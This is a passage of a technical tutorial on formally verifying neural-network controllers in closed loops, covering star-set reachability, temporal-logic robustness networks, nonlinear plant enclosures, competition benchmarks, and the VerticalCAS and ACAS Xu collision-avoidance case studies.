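The next state therefore lies in [0, 0.6], which is the exact range. Repeating the calculation with the triangle for [0, 0.6] proves that this interval is invariant. The bounds on u are linear functions of x, so the plant's growth and the controller's correction can still cancel.

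### The premises of the proof

The exact proof for a finite run depends on five premises:

1. The analyst knows the plant's equations.
2. The initial set is a polyhedron or a finite union of polyhedra.
3. The plant and the controller are both piecewise affine.
4. Linear inequalities define the unsafe set.
5. The horizon is finite.

Under these premises, the procedure is sound and complete. Each premise fails in a different way.

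If the plant's equations are wrong, the proof does not apply to the real plant. Suppose the real scalar plant is x′ = 1.3x + u. A run from 1 then moves to 0.7, so the bound of 0.6 is false. *OVERT* raises this objection to methods that replace the plant with a model fitted to data. Such a model may leave out some of the real plant's behaviour, so the absence of counterexamples in the model does not prove that the plant has none.

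The plant equations do not have to be perfect, however, as long as their error has a known bound. For example, the plant can be modeled as x′ = 1.2x + u + ε, where ε can take any value from 0 to 0.1 at each step. For states between 0 and 1, this covers every growth factor from 1.2 to 1.3. The image of [0, 1] is now [0, 0.7], which is again invariant, so x ≤ 0.7 from step 1 onwards for all these plants. The exact computation can handle polyhedral error sets, but each step adds new coefficients to the star sets.

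A curved initial set, such as a disc, gives every later set curved boundaries. The analyst can enclose the disc in a polygon and use that instead. A safety proof for the polygon also covers the disc, but a violation found for the polygon may start in a corner outside the disc. Using more sides makes this less likely.

If the closed-loop dynamics are not piecewise linear, as with the v² drag term in the cruise-control example, even a polyhedral initial set usually has a curved image. No finite list of linear inequalities can describe that image exactly, so the analyst has to work with over-approximations.

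Curved specifications affect only the overlap test, and its difficulty depends on which way the boundary curves. Suppose a drone must stay at least 5 m from a mast. To check one polyhedron of reachable positions, a solver finds the point nearest to the mast, which is a convex quadratic problem with efficient exact methods. If the drone must instead stay within 5 m of the mast, the solver must find the farthest point. This lies at a corner of the polyhedron, and in many dimensions there can be a huge number of corners.

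Without a finite horizon, the overlap tests never end unless the analyst finds an invariant set. The scalar loop produced one after a single step, but forward computation may never produce one. For example, if x′ = x/2 and the initial set is [0.5, 1], the reachable sets are [0.25, 0.5], [0.125, 0.25] and so on, and each contains states that no earlier set contained. The interval [0, 1] is invariant and contains them all, but the analyst has to propose it separately. Methods that search for certificates like this one avoid unrolling the loop, though Akinwande and colleagues note that certificates are often hard to compute.

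### Claims about several moments in a run

An unsafe set expresses a requirement about one moment at a time. Other requirements connect different moments, such as requiring a car to restore its safe distance within three steps whenever the gap becomes too small. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for such requirements. An STL formula combines inequalities of the form μ(x) ≥ 0 using "and", "or", and the operators "always" and "eventually", which apply over stated time intervals.

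Each formula has a robustness score that measures how far a run is from changing between satisfying and violating it. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, use these rules for the score at step k:

| Formula | Score at step k |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(xₖ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
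| always φ, from a to b steps ahead | the smallest score of φ at steps k + a to k + b |
| eventually φ, from a to b steps ahead | the largest score of φ at steps k + a to k + b |

The operator "φ until ψ" combines minima and maxima in the same way. A negation can move inwards until it only reverses an inequality, so it needs no separate rule. A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. *GradSTL* (2025) describes an implementation of STL for machine learning and includes a formal proof that the score agrees with the logic's ordinary true-or-false meaning.

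In the scalar loop, a run from 1 is at 0.6 for all of steps 1 to 3, so its score for the formula "always x ≤ 0.7 from step 1 to step 3" is 0.1. A run from 0.2 visits 0.24, 0.288 and 0.3456, so its score is about 0.354.

If the inequalities are linear, the score is a piecewise-affine function of the run, because ReLU can compute minima and maxima exactly:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

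In the formula for the minimum, the ReLU term equals a − b when a ≥ b, so the result is b. Otherwise the term is zero and the result is a. The formula for the maximum works similarly, but gives a when a ≥ b and b otherwise.

Hashemi and colleagues use an equivalent version in which every value passes through ReLU:

min(a, b) = ½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)].

Changing the last two minus signs to plus signs gives the maximum. Their lemma lists the matrices for the maximum in the wrong order, so an implementer should use the same order as for the minimum.

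To find the smallest of many values, the construction compares them in pairs, then compares the winners, and so on. The 51 scores from step 0 to step 50 need six rounds. Neurons that copy their input carry forward any value not needed until a later round. The construction turns every STL formula with linear inequalities and a finite horizon into a ReLU network, which Hashemi and colleagues call STL2NN. The formula determines all the network's weights, so no training is needed. The network's depth grows with the logarithm of the run's length and in proportion to the size of the formula.

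Scoring whole runs can also prove reach claims that a tool misses when it checks each Rₜ against the goal separately. Let x′ = x + 1, with initial set [0, 1] and goal [1.2, 2.4]. The sets R₁ = [1, 2] and R₂ = [2, 3] both extend beyond the goal, so neither separate check proves that every run reaches it. But every run with x₀ ≥ 0.2 is in the goal at step 1, and every run with x₀ ≤ 0.4 is in it at step 2. The score for "eventually in the goal, at step 1 or 2" has a minimum of 0.1, at x₀ = 0.3, so every run reaches the goal.

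The separate sets R₁ and R₂ do not record which state at step 1 leads to which state at step 2, just as the separate ranges in the scalar loop did not record which command belonged to which state. The score takes the maximum over the steps of one run before the analyst looks for the worst starting state, so computing it requires the whole run.

### Plant, controller and formula as one network

Hashemi and colleagues build a network that takes the starting state s₀ and produces the whole run. Each step has its own block, which copies all the states so far and adds the next one, computed by the controller and the plant. The network is called a trapezium network because its layers widen as the run gets longer. Its last block passes the run to STL2NN, whose single output is the robustness score of the formula φ. The combined network therefore computes this score as a function R_φ(s₀) of the starting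 state.

Proving the specification now means proving that a single network output, the score, is positive for every input in the initial set. If the controller uses ReLU and the plant is linear or is itself a ReLU network, exact star sets give the exact range of scores. If the minimum score is positive, the specification holds for every starting state. If it is negative, some starting state violates the specification, and the star containing the minimum gives that state's coordinates.

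For their first three experiments, Hashemi and colleagues trained a ReLU network to serve as each plant, using between 1 and 1.5 million samples per plant from known equations. Two of the plants are nonlinear systems with two and three state variables. Their controllers must bring the state to a target region within a time window and avoid two unsafe regions on the way. The third is the cruise-control system with the same initial set as before. Its formula requires that whenever the gap falls below 10 + 1.4 v_ego, it exceeds 12 + 1.4 v_ego within three steps. In a fourth experiment, they tested a linear version of the cruise-control plant, without air drag.

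They ran each problem with exact star sets and with an approximate variant that encloses unstable neurons instead of splitting the set:

| Plant | Steps | Exact range of scores | Time | Approximate range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, trained network | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |
| Three variables, trained network | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 s |
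| Cruise control, trained network | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |
| Cruise control, linear | 53 | 17.1 to 39.0 | 139 s | 17.1 to 39.0 | 5.5 s |

For cruise control, the score is far enough above zero that the approximate method also proves the claim, and does so more than ten times faster. For the other two systems, only the exact method succeeds. The combined networks are very deep. The first has 900 layers for the run, because each of the 100 steps adds six hidden layers from the controller and three from the plant, and another 15 layers for the formula.

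The results for the trained plants are proofs about those networks, and *OVERT*'s objection to fitted models applies to them. Training reduces the prediction error on the samples but does not limit the error at every state. The three-variable system has a score of less than 0.006, so a small modelling error could change the verdict. The linear cruise-control result avoids this weakness because its plant is a known equation, although that equation leaves out drag.

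Another experiment with a known linear plant required the state to enter a series of successively smaller regions over 60 steps. The controller had three hidden layers of 30 neurons. Exact analysis of the whole initial square took too long, so Hashemi and colleagues divided it into 25 smaller squares and proved the claim on each. The proofs took between 5.8 s and 3,199 s each, and about 4.3 hours in total.

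They also tried formulas with no physical meaning on the same small plant and controller. Verifying that the state visits two regions in order took 78 s, three regions took 1,955 s, and four took 2,369 s. When they moved the time window for the last visit one step later, the scores ranged from −0.327 to 0.104, so some starting states satisfy the new formula and others violate it.

If the controller or the plant uses tanh, exact star sets no longer apply, so Hashemi and colleagues use sampling with a Lipschitz constant instead. A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that moving the starting state by a distance d changes the score by at most Ld. If every corner of a box has a score of at least m > 0 and the box's diagonal is shorter than m/L, the score is positive everywhere in the box. If the diagonal is too long, the algorithm splits the box and tries again. If a corner has a negative score,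 the algorithm returns that corner as a counterexample.

The paper calls this method sound and complete, but the splitting can continue forever if the lowest score is exactly zero. It ends if the lowest score is clearly above or below zero. A small tanh system took three rounds of splitting and 90 s. The test on a quadrotor with six state variables divided the initial set into 64 boxes, which took about 125 minutes each on average. For plants given by general nonlinear equations, the paper's upper bounds on L were too large to produce a conclusive result.

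### Enclosing a nonlinear plant

The equations for most physical plants contain products, squares or trigonometric functions, so the plant's part of each step is curved even when the controller is a ReLU network. *OVERT* encloses these functions between piecewise-affine bounds and represents the network exactly.

The algorithm first breaks the plant's equations into operations with one or two inputs. For example, it rewrites sin(x² + y − log z) as

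v₁ = x², v₂ = v₁ + y, v₃ = log z, v₄ = v₂ − v₃, v₅ = sin v₄.

The sum and the difference are already linear. The square, the logarithm and the sine each depend on a single variable, so the algorithm can replace each equation with upper and lower bounds made of straight segments. For a product xy, it shifts the variables so that both are positive, then converts the product into exp(log x + log y).

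Where the function curves upwards, a straight line between two points on its graph (a secant) lies above the function, and a tangent lies below it. *OVERT* places the segment ends to minimize the area between the bound and the function. It then moves the bounds slightly apart to allow for rounding errors.

The drag term in the cruise-control example shows how tight such bounds can be. For speeds between 20 and 30 m/s, the secant through the end points and the tangent at the midpoint give

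50v − 625 ≤ v² ≤ 50v − 600.

The gap is 25, and the equation multiplies v² by 0.0001, so the uncertainty in the rate of change of the acceleration is only 0.0025. With five segments of 2 m/s each, the gap in v² shrinks to 1. More segments make the enclosure tighter but give the solver more pieces to process.

The bounds consist of minima and maxima of linear functions, so they fit into the same mixed-integer program as the ReLU controller. In this program, each state has a small range of possible successors instead of one. The true successor is always in that range, so a proof that covers the whole range also holds for the original plant, unlike a proof for a fitted model.

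A violation in the enclosed system may be spurious, so the analyst can check it by simulating the original discrete-time equations from the starting state that the solver returns. If the simulated run violates the specification, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the enclosure was too loose at that point, and the analyst can try more segments.

Errors can also build up from step to step. The simplest approach computes a box around the reachable states and starts the next step from that box alone. *OVERT* calls such a box a concrete set. Each new box adds states that no run can reach, and the next step carries them forward, which is called the wrapping effect. The alternative is a symbolic computation, which keeps the equations for several steps in one program and computes a box only at the end. This preserves the links between steps, but the program grows with each step.

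*OVERT* combines the two approaches. It computes quick one-step boxes to find the ranges over which the bounds on the plant must hold. At selected steps, it uses all the equations since the last selected step to compute a tighter box, then continues from that box. With intervals of 5, 10 and 5 steps, for example, it computes the tighter boxes at steps 5, 15 and 20.

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) reduces the size of the program by keeping the geometry of functions with several variables. Its algorithm, OvertPoly, places a grid over the variables and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. It then divides the grid into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and connects the lower and upper values at the corners of each one to form a polyhedron. Together, the polyhedra enclose the function's graph.

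Akinwande and colleagues use the running example of a car with a position, a steering angle θ and a speed v, whose position changes at the rates v cos θ and v sin θ. Their algorithm bounds v and cos θ separately, transfers both sets of bounds to a common grid, and combines them to enclose the product v cos θ. The controller has 500 hidden neurons and must bring the car into a small goal region within 50 steps of 0.2 s, despite a small disturbance in the speed. They report better results on their benchmarks than both the earlier *OVERT* tool and CORA.

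Both algorithms analyse discrete steps. For a plant that moves continuously between commands, Clavière and colleagues use validated simulation, which encloses every solution of the differential equation that starts in a given box of states, over a whole time interval. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli, 2023) instead builds a larger system whose state is the lower and upper corners of a box. Simulating this system once gives boxes that contain all runs of the original loop. This takes little computation, but the boxes don't record how the variables depend on each other.

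## What has been proved in practice: aircraft collision avoidance

Developers of verification tools usually report results on problems they chose themselves, which makes the tools hard to compare. ARCH-COMP, the competition mentioned earlier, gives every tool the same problems. It runs each year alongside a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems, and in 2026 its category for neural-network controllers ran for the eighth time. All the tools run on one server with a 64-core processor, so their times are comparable, although some of the differences in speed come from the programming languages the tools are written in. The organisers call the competition friendly and do not rank the results.

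In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach were tested on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts barely changed. Eleven of the benchmarks were each settled by at least one tool, counting CartPole, where CORA succeeded only on a smaller initial set. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs.

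The unsolved benchmark is a docking manoeuvre, in which a spacecraft must slow down as it approaches another. For 40 s, its speed must stay below 0.2 plus 0.002054 times the distance between them. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear specification, but the initial set also leaves very little room for loose bounds. At the nearest starting position, the limit is about 0.403 and the highest starting speed is 0.396. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198.

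### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS belongs to ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Every second it advises the pilot of one aircraft, the "ownship", on how to climb or descend to avoid another, the "intruder". Three numbers describe the encounter: the intruder's altitude h relative to the ownship in feet, the ownship's climb rate r in feet per second, and the time τ in seconds until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. The intruder flies level, and τ falls by one each second.

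The controller consists of nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network reads h, r and τ, has five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and outputs nine scores. The advisory with the highest score goes to the pilot and also selects the network for the next second. The choices are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", a climb or descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, and strengthened climbs and descents of at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min. (The benchmark's description gives these rates in feet per second, which would be supersonic.)

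The pilot responds with an acceleration a, and one second later the state is

h′ = h − r − a/2, r′ = r + a.

Under "clear of conflict", the pilot may choose an acceleration of −g/8, 0 or g/8, where g is 32.2 ft/s². "Do not descend" and the ordinary climb advisory allow g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, while a strengthened climb allows only g/3. The advisories against climbing use the same values with the opposite sign. If one of these advisories repeats and the aircraft already complies with it, the acceleration is zero.

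Each run starts with τ = 25, "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, and the intruder 129 to 133 ft below. The ownship descends towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. At each of the next ten steps, the vertical gap must exceed 100 ft, whatever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses.

This loop is well suited to reachability analysis. For a given climb rate, only h varies at the start, so the initial set is a line segment 4 ft long. If the network gives the same advisory along the whole segment and the pilot's response is fixed, every state moves by the same amount and the segment keeps its length. The segment splits only where the advisory changes, and linear inequalities on the network's scores describe those places. With ten steps and 100 hidden neurons per network, the segment has few chances to split.

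Some tools cannot efficiently follow all the pilot's choices, so the benchmark lets them fix a rule. The "middle" rule always takes the middle acceleration, and the "worst" rule takes the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder. These are the 2026 results:

| Rule | Initial climb rate | Verdict | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | −19.5 | verified | 0.215 s | 0.281 s | 0.022 s |
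| Middle | −22.5 | verified | 0.129 s | 0.386 s | 0.001 s |
| Middle | −25.5 | falsified | 0.065 s | 0.030 s | 0.0003 s |
| Middle | −28.5 | falsified | 0.064 s | 0.034 s | 0.0003 s |
| Worst | −19.5 | verified | 0.118 s | 0.269 s | not run |
| Worst | −22.5 | falsified | 0.061 s | 0.204 s | not run |
| Worst | −25.5 | falsified | 0.042 s | 0.030 s | not run |
| Worst | −28.5 | falsified | 0.032 s | 0.040 s | not run |

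The tools' results agree wherever they ran the same case. The developers of CORA and JuliaReach had to write special programs because neither tool supports switching between networks. The immrax team submitted no VerticalCAS result.

All three tools over-approximate the network's outputs, but in this benchmark that need not enlarge the set of states. CROWN-Reach bounds the nine scores and checks that the same advisory wins for every state in the set. Loose bounds are enough if they still establish one winner, and the next segment is then exact apart from rounding. In the previous year's competition, NNV reached the same eight verdicts in 3.4 to 5.4 s each (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). NNV can compute exact or approximate star sets, and the report does not specify which it used here.

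The falsified cases at −25.5 and −28.5 reveal little about the networks. If the pilot climbs as hard as the rules ever allow, with a = g/3 in both of the first two seconds, the altitude difference at step 2 is

h₂ = h₀ − 2r − 2g/3.

At a rate of −28.5, this equals h₀ + 35.5, so even a start at −133 ft ends at −97.5 ft, inside the forbidden zone. At −25.5, it equals h₀ + 29.5, and the starts nearest the intruder also end inside the zone. No choice of advisories could therefore satisfy the specification at either rate.

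At −22.5, the outcome can depend on how hard the pilot accelerates. If the network advises an ordinary climb from the first step, the middle acceleration keeps h at −102.8 ft or lower from the nearest start, but a pilot who accelerates upward at g/4 reaches −97.7 ft at step 3. The specification covers both pilots, so the full claim is false at −22.5 because of the violation under the worst rule, even though the table shows "verified" for the middle rule.

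In the remaining case, −19.5, the tools proved the claim under two fixed rules. The worst rule does not cover every other response, because it picks the worst acceleration for one step at a time. A pilot who climbs harder at first may receive a milder advisory a second later and then follow a path that neither rule produces. With up to three choices at each of ten steps, there are at most 59,049 sequences of responses. Checking them all at 0.02 s each would take roughly twenty minutes, so a full proof looks feasible.

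The ten-step horizon also limits the claim. After the last step τ is still 15, so the aircraft remain horizontally apart throughout the period checked. Verification therefore does not cover the moment when the aircraft pass each other. A falsified case shows a loss of vertical separation, but not yet a near collision.

### Closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead. Each second it issues either "clear of conflict" or a left or right turn, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The original design looks up its advisories in tables of more than 2 GB, too large for older avionics. A proposed replacement approximates the tables with 45 ReLU networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which together take up about 3 MB.

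The ACAS Xu run times given earlier are for proofs about a single evaluation of one network. A typical property requires the network to command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how they move and on every later advisory.

Clavière and colleagues analysed the closed loop for two aircraft at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s, and the intruder flies on a straight course at 600 ft/s. A run starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 ft of the ownship, from any direction, and ends when it leaves that circle. A distance below 500 ft counts as a collision.

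They divided the initial set into 198,764 boxes and followed each one forwards, using validated simulation for the aircraft and interval-based bounds for the networks. They also tracked the current command for each box, which was possible because there are only five commands. If the network could give several commands on a box, that box produced several new ones, so the number of boxes could multiply by five every second. Whenever a starting box had led to more than five boxes, the program merged the closest ones that shared a command. This kept the computation manageable but added states that no run can reach. If the program could not prove a starting box safe, it cut the box into eight, and it could cut each unproved piece into eight once more.

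After about 12 days on 24 processor cores, the proof covered 90.3% of the initial set and was inconclusive for the other 9.7%. Coverage fell to around 75% for intruders ahead and to one side, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues suggest that these encounters are the most critical. The lower coverage does not establish that the controller is worse there, because looser bounds could also cause it. They propose using the partial proof in a monitor that switches to a more robust controller when an encounter starts in an unproved box.

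Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided such inconclusive results by working backwards and changing the controller so that it rounds the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and the analyst can run it on each one, whatever the network's size or activation function.

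The search works backward from the collision states, which it divides into small polyhedra. During a steady turn the velocity vector rotates at a constant rate, so the motion is linear in the positions and velocity components. A linear map of a star set can therefore undo one second of flight exactly. The program lists the grid cells that overlap the earlier set, runs the networks on them, and keeps those where the networks output the command that produced the motion. It then repeats the process from these cells. If none remain, no run can reach that part of the collision set. If an earlier state lies more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, beyond the system's range, the rounded system has a path to a collision.

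Bak and Tran first tried the full operating range, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft/s and all headings. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision within a minute. When they replayed the starting states on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one run, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In another, the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180° a few seconds before the collision, and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

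They then restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and proved the rounded system safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. It failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and a finer grid led to a collision in the unrounded system at 964.1 ft/s, in an encounter where the vertical gap was also closing. Random testing would probably have missed this collision. In 150 million simulated encounters of that type, about seven ended in a collision, and the ownship flew no faster than 343 ft/s in any of them.

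In theory, repeatedly halving the grid spacing must eventually produce either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original system. The proof does not transfer to the original networks, as Bak and Tran point out, so a manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding step into the aircraft.

### Timing, arithmetic and the plant model

Whether a claim about a controller is true can depend on how often the controller updates. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = u, the controller is u = −4x, and the claim is that x, starting from 1, is at most 0.12 after half a second. If the controller acts continuously, x falls only to e⁻², or about 0.135, so the claim is false. If it updates every 0.05 s and holds its command in between, each update multiplies x by 0.8, and x is about 0.107 after ten updates, so the claim is true. x falls faster in this case because each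 held command was computed from an earlier, larger value of x. With updates every 0.6 s, each update multiplies x by −1.4, so x swings further from zero each time.

The opposite single-pendulum verdicts described in the first section are an example from the competition. Sasaki and colleagues name Attitude Control, which concerns a rotating rigid body, as a second case, but the pendulum is clearer evidence because their table marks the immrax result for Attitude Control as falsified while their text describes it as verified.

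The two ACAS Xu studies also differ in timing. In Clavière and colleagues' model, a command takes effect one second after the network reads the state, during which the ownship flies 700 ft. Bak and Tran let the command take effect immediately and check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, get 2,400 ft closer between checks. This is more than the 1,000 ft width of the collision circle, so the checks could miss a collision. Clavière and colleagues' boxes cover all the moments in between, and Bak and Tran note that enlarging their sets would do the same.

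Rounding error can enter a proof through the verification tool. A linear-programming solver works with a limited number of digits and accepts small violations of its constraints, so it can misjudge whether a very thin set is empty. Bak and Tran warn that floating-point errors sometimes make network verifiers unsound. Their method runs the networks instead of analyzing each layer, which removes this risk for the network part of the proof if the aircraft's computer performs the same arithmetic.

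The other place is the controller in use, where the chip computes a slightly different function from the one described by a proof about real-number arithmetic. The difference is usually tiny, but a steep network can magnify it. Near 0.6, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000006 apart. The spiked controller from the first section has a slope of eight million, so its command jumps by almost 0.5 between neighbouring positions. In VerticalCAS, when two advisories have nearly equal scores, an error in the last digit can change the advisory and therefore the aircraft's acceleration. A proof can allow for this by requiring the winning score to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error.

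The plant model rests on assumptions that computation cannot check. In both ACAS Xu studies, the intruder flies straight at constant speed and the ownship follows every advisory exactly, with perfect sensor readings. Because these assumptions favour the system, a collision found under them is stronger evidence against it. An earlier simulation study with uncertain sensing and control put the probability of a near collision at about 10⁻⁴, but left unclear whether the uncertainty or the system was the cause. Bak and Tran's collisions occur without that uncertainty, so the system itself is at fault.

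The same assumptions leave gaps in a safety proof. The result for ownship speeds above 1,000 ft/s does not rule out a collision with an intruder that turns. An analyst could let the intruder's turn rate vary within a range, much as the error term ε does in the scalar loop, but each state would then have many possible predecessors and the sets would grow faster.

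## Activations that are not piecewise linear

Polyhedra can represent the reachable set of a ReLU network exactly because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, but they can't do so for curved activations. Xiang and Johnson pointed out in 2018 that designers of controllers for complex nonlinear systems often choose tanh, logistic (sigmoid) or Gaussian functions, while most verification methods of the time targeted ReLU. A proof is still possible with a curved activation. For example, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified a quadrotor controller with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons.

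### A segment that becomes a curve

Take a network with one input x and two tanh neurons whose weights are 1 and 2. Its output is the point (tanh x, tanh 2x). If t stands for tanh x, the double-angle formula gives

tanh 2x = 2t / (1 + t²),

so as x runs from −1 to 1, the output moves along a curve that bends everywhere except at the origin.

This curve is not a finite union of polyhedra. A polyhedron contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and the curve contains no straight segment, so any polyhedron within the curve has at most one point. Finitely many such polyhedra cannot cover the curve, which has infinitely many points. The exact method can store only finite unions of polyhedra, so it cannot store this curve, even though the input set was only a line segment and passed through only one layer.

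A single tanh neuron maps the interval [−1, 1] to about [−0.762, 0.762], which is a polyhedron. A threshold on its output is also easy to handle, because tanh s ≥ 0.5 is equivalent to s ≥ 0.549, up to rounding. The competition's navigation controllers have ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output layer, so the ReLU method could find the exact range of each command. In a closed loop, however, the analyst has to keep each state paired with its command, and the pairs (x, tanh x) form a curve.

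*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that even when nonlinear polynomials are allowed, no finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities exactly describes the pairs (x, sigmoid(x)) on an interval. If one did, e⁻ˣ would be an algebraic function of x, because e⁻ˣ = (1 − y)/y when y = sigmoid(x). But the exponential function is not algebraic.

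### Which activations keep the exact method

Several activations other than ReLU are piecewise linear:

LeakyReLU(s) = max(γs, s), with γ between 0 and 1

HardTanh(s) = max(−1, min(1, s))

HardSigmoid(s) = max(0, min(1, s/6 + 1/2)), in one common version.

Antal and colleagues give exact star-set algorithms for parameterized versions of all three, and for the unit step, which jumps from one constant to another. For leaky ReLU, the algorithm cuts the set at zero as before, but multiplies the negative half's coordinate by γ instead of replacing it with zero. Hard tanh needs cuts at −1 and 1, which can produce three pieces, so a network with k such neurons can produce up to 3ᵏ polyhedra, compared with 2ᵏ for ReLU. The unit step needs care at the jump, because a point exactly on the threshold belongs to only one of the two pieces.

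Sigmoid, tanh and GELU (the input multiplied by the standard normal distribution function) are curved, so they do not allow this treatment. Softmax, which turns scores s₁, …, sₙ into the probabilities exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), is also curved. But softmax preserves the order of the scores, so if a controller only picks the option with the highest probability, the analyst can drop the softmax and compare the scores with linear inequalities, as in VerticalCAS. The curvature matters when the controller uses the probabilities themselves, for example to blend the commands of several sub-controllers.

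### One neuron between two parallel lines

The simplest replacement for a curved activation is a pair of lines with the curve between them. For tanh on [−1, 1], draw the chord, which is the straight line through the two end points of the curve. Its slope is tanh 1, or about 0.762. Then shift the chord up and down until both copies touch the curve. The result is

|tanh z − 0.762z| ≤ 0.082 for every z between −1 and 1.

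The largest gap between tanh and the chord, 0.082, occurs where the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh² z, equals the chord's slope, 0.762. This happens at z = 0.534, where tanh z is 0.488 and the chord is at 0.407.

In a star set, the neuron's output becomes 0.762z + β, where β is a new coefficient between −0.082 and 0.082. The layer produces only one star from each input star, however many neurons it has. The output still tends to increase with z, so the star keeps the command linked to the state.

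For an unstable ReLU neuron, the approximate star method adds one variable and three inequalities, which describe the triangle used earlier. Antal and colleagues note that no convex enclosure made of linear inequalities is tighter. Tanh has no tightest enclosure of this kind, because the smallest convex set around its curve has curved edges, and each added tangent line brings the enclosure a little closer to that set.

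The width of the band depends on the range of the neuron's input. Halving the range to [−0.5, 0.5] reduces the half-width from 0.082 to 0.014, nearly a factor of six. On a range of length h that lies entirely on one side of zero, the chord is at most 0.096h² from the curve, so halving the range cuts this bound to a quarter.

### How the error grows, and what splitting does

A later neuron adds up the errors of the neurons that feed it, each multiplied by the size of its weight. If twenty tanh neurons each have an error of up to 0.082 and the next layer gives each a weight of 0.5, the sum can be off by 0.82. This error widens the later neuron's input range, which makes the next band wider.

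The same feedback occurs between time steps. With the controller u = −0.3 tanh x, every run of the earlier plant x′ = 1.2x + u from the initial set [−1.05, 1.05] converges to zero, because the controller outweighs the plant's growth whenever |x| is below about 1.29. After one step, the true reachable set is [−1.0255, 1.0255].

On the initial set, the chord has slope 0.7446 and the band has half-width 0.091. Substituting the band for tanh gives

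x′ = 0.9766x ± 0.0273,

so the computed set after one step is [−1.0528, 1.0528], which is larger than the initial set. The wider set gives a wider band at the second step, and the computed set keeps growing although the true one shrinks to a point. For the slightly smaller initial set [−1, 1], the computed set shrinks instead. A small change in the initial set can therefore decide whether the enclosure converges or blows up.

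Splitting the interval at zero fixes the example. On [0, 1.05], tanh is never below its chord, so x′ is at most 0.9766x, which is at most 1.0255. The same reasoning applies to [−1.05, 0] with the signs reversed. After one step, both pieces lie within [−1.0255, 1.0255], and from there the enclosure shrinks at every step even without splitting.

Splitting never removes all the error, because tanh is curved on every interval. But a safety proof doesn't require zero error. If the true reachable sets keep a positive distance from the unsafe set over a finite horizon, small enough pieces bring the total error below that distance. If a true reachable set touches the boundary of the unsafe set without entering it, no amount of splitting is enough. Splitting can also require too much computation long before the pieces are small enough, especially when the initial set varies in many dimensions.

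### Taylor models

A polynomial can follow the curvature that a linear bound must widen to enclose. Taylor models, introduced by Berz and Makino in the 1990s, represent each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus a remainder, an interval that contains the polynomial's error.

To pass a Taylor model through an activation, the algorithm first bounds the range of the neuron's input. It then replaces the activation with its Taylor polynomial at the centre of that range, and substitutes the stored polynomial into this Taylor polynomial. The result can contain terms above the chosen degree. The algorithm drops these terms and adds bounds on them, and on the Taylor polynomial's error, to the remainder.

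Suppose a neuron's input is z = 0.5s ± 0.01, where s is a starting state between −1 and 1. The cubic Taylor polynomial of tanh at zero is z − z³/3, so the output is

0.5s − 0.0417s³ ± 0.014.

About 0.010 of the new remainder comes from the old remainder, which tanh cannot enlarge because its slope never exceeds 1. The other 0.004 is the cubic's approximation error.

The error grows quickly as the range widens, because a Taylor polynomial matches the function at one point only. For tanh, the largest errors are:

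| Range of the input | Parallel band | Taylor cubic | Chebyshev cubic (see below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.008 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.28 | 1.63 | 0.07 |

On [−1, 1], the Taylor cubic for tanh is already slightly worse than a straight band, and on [−2, 2] its error is larger than any value tanh can take.

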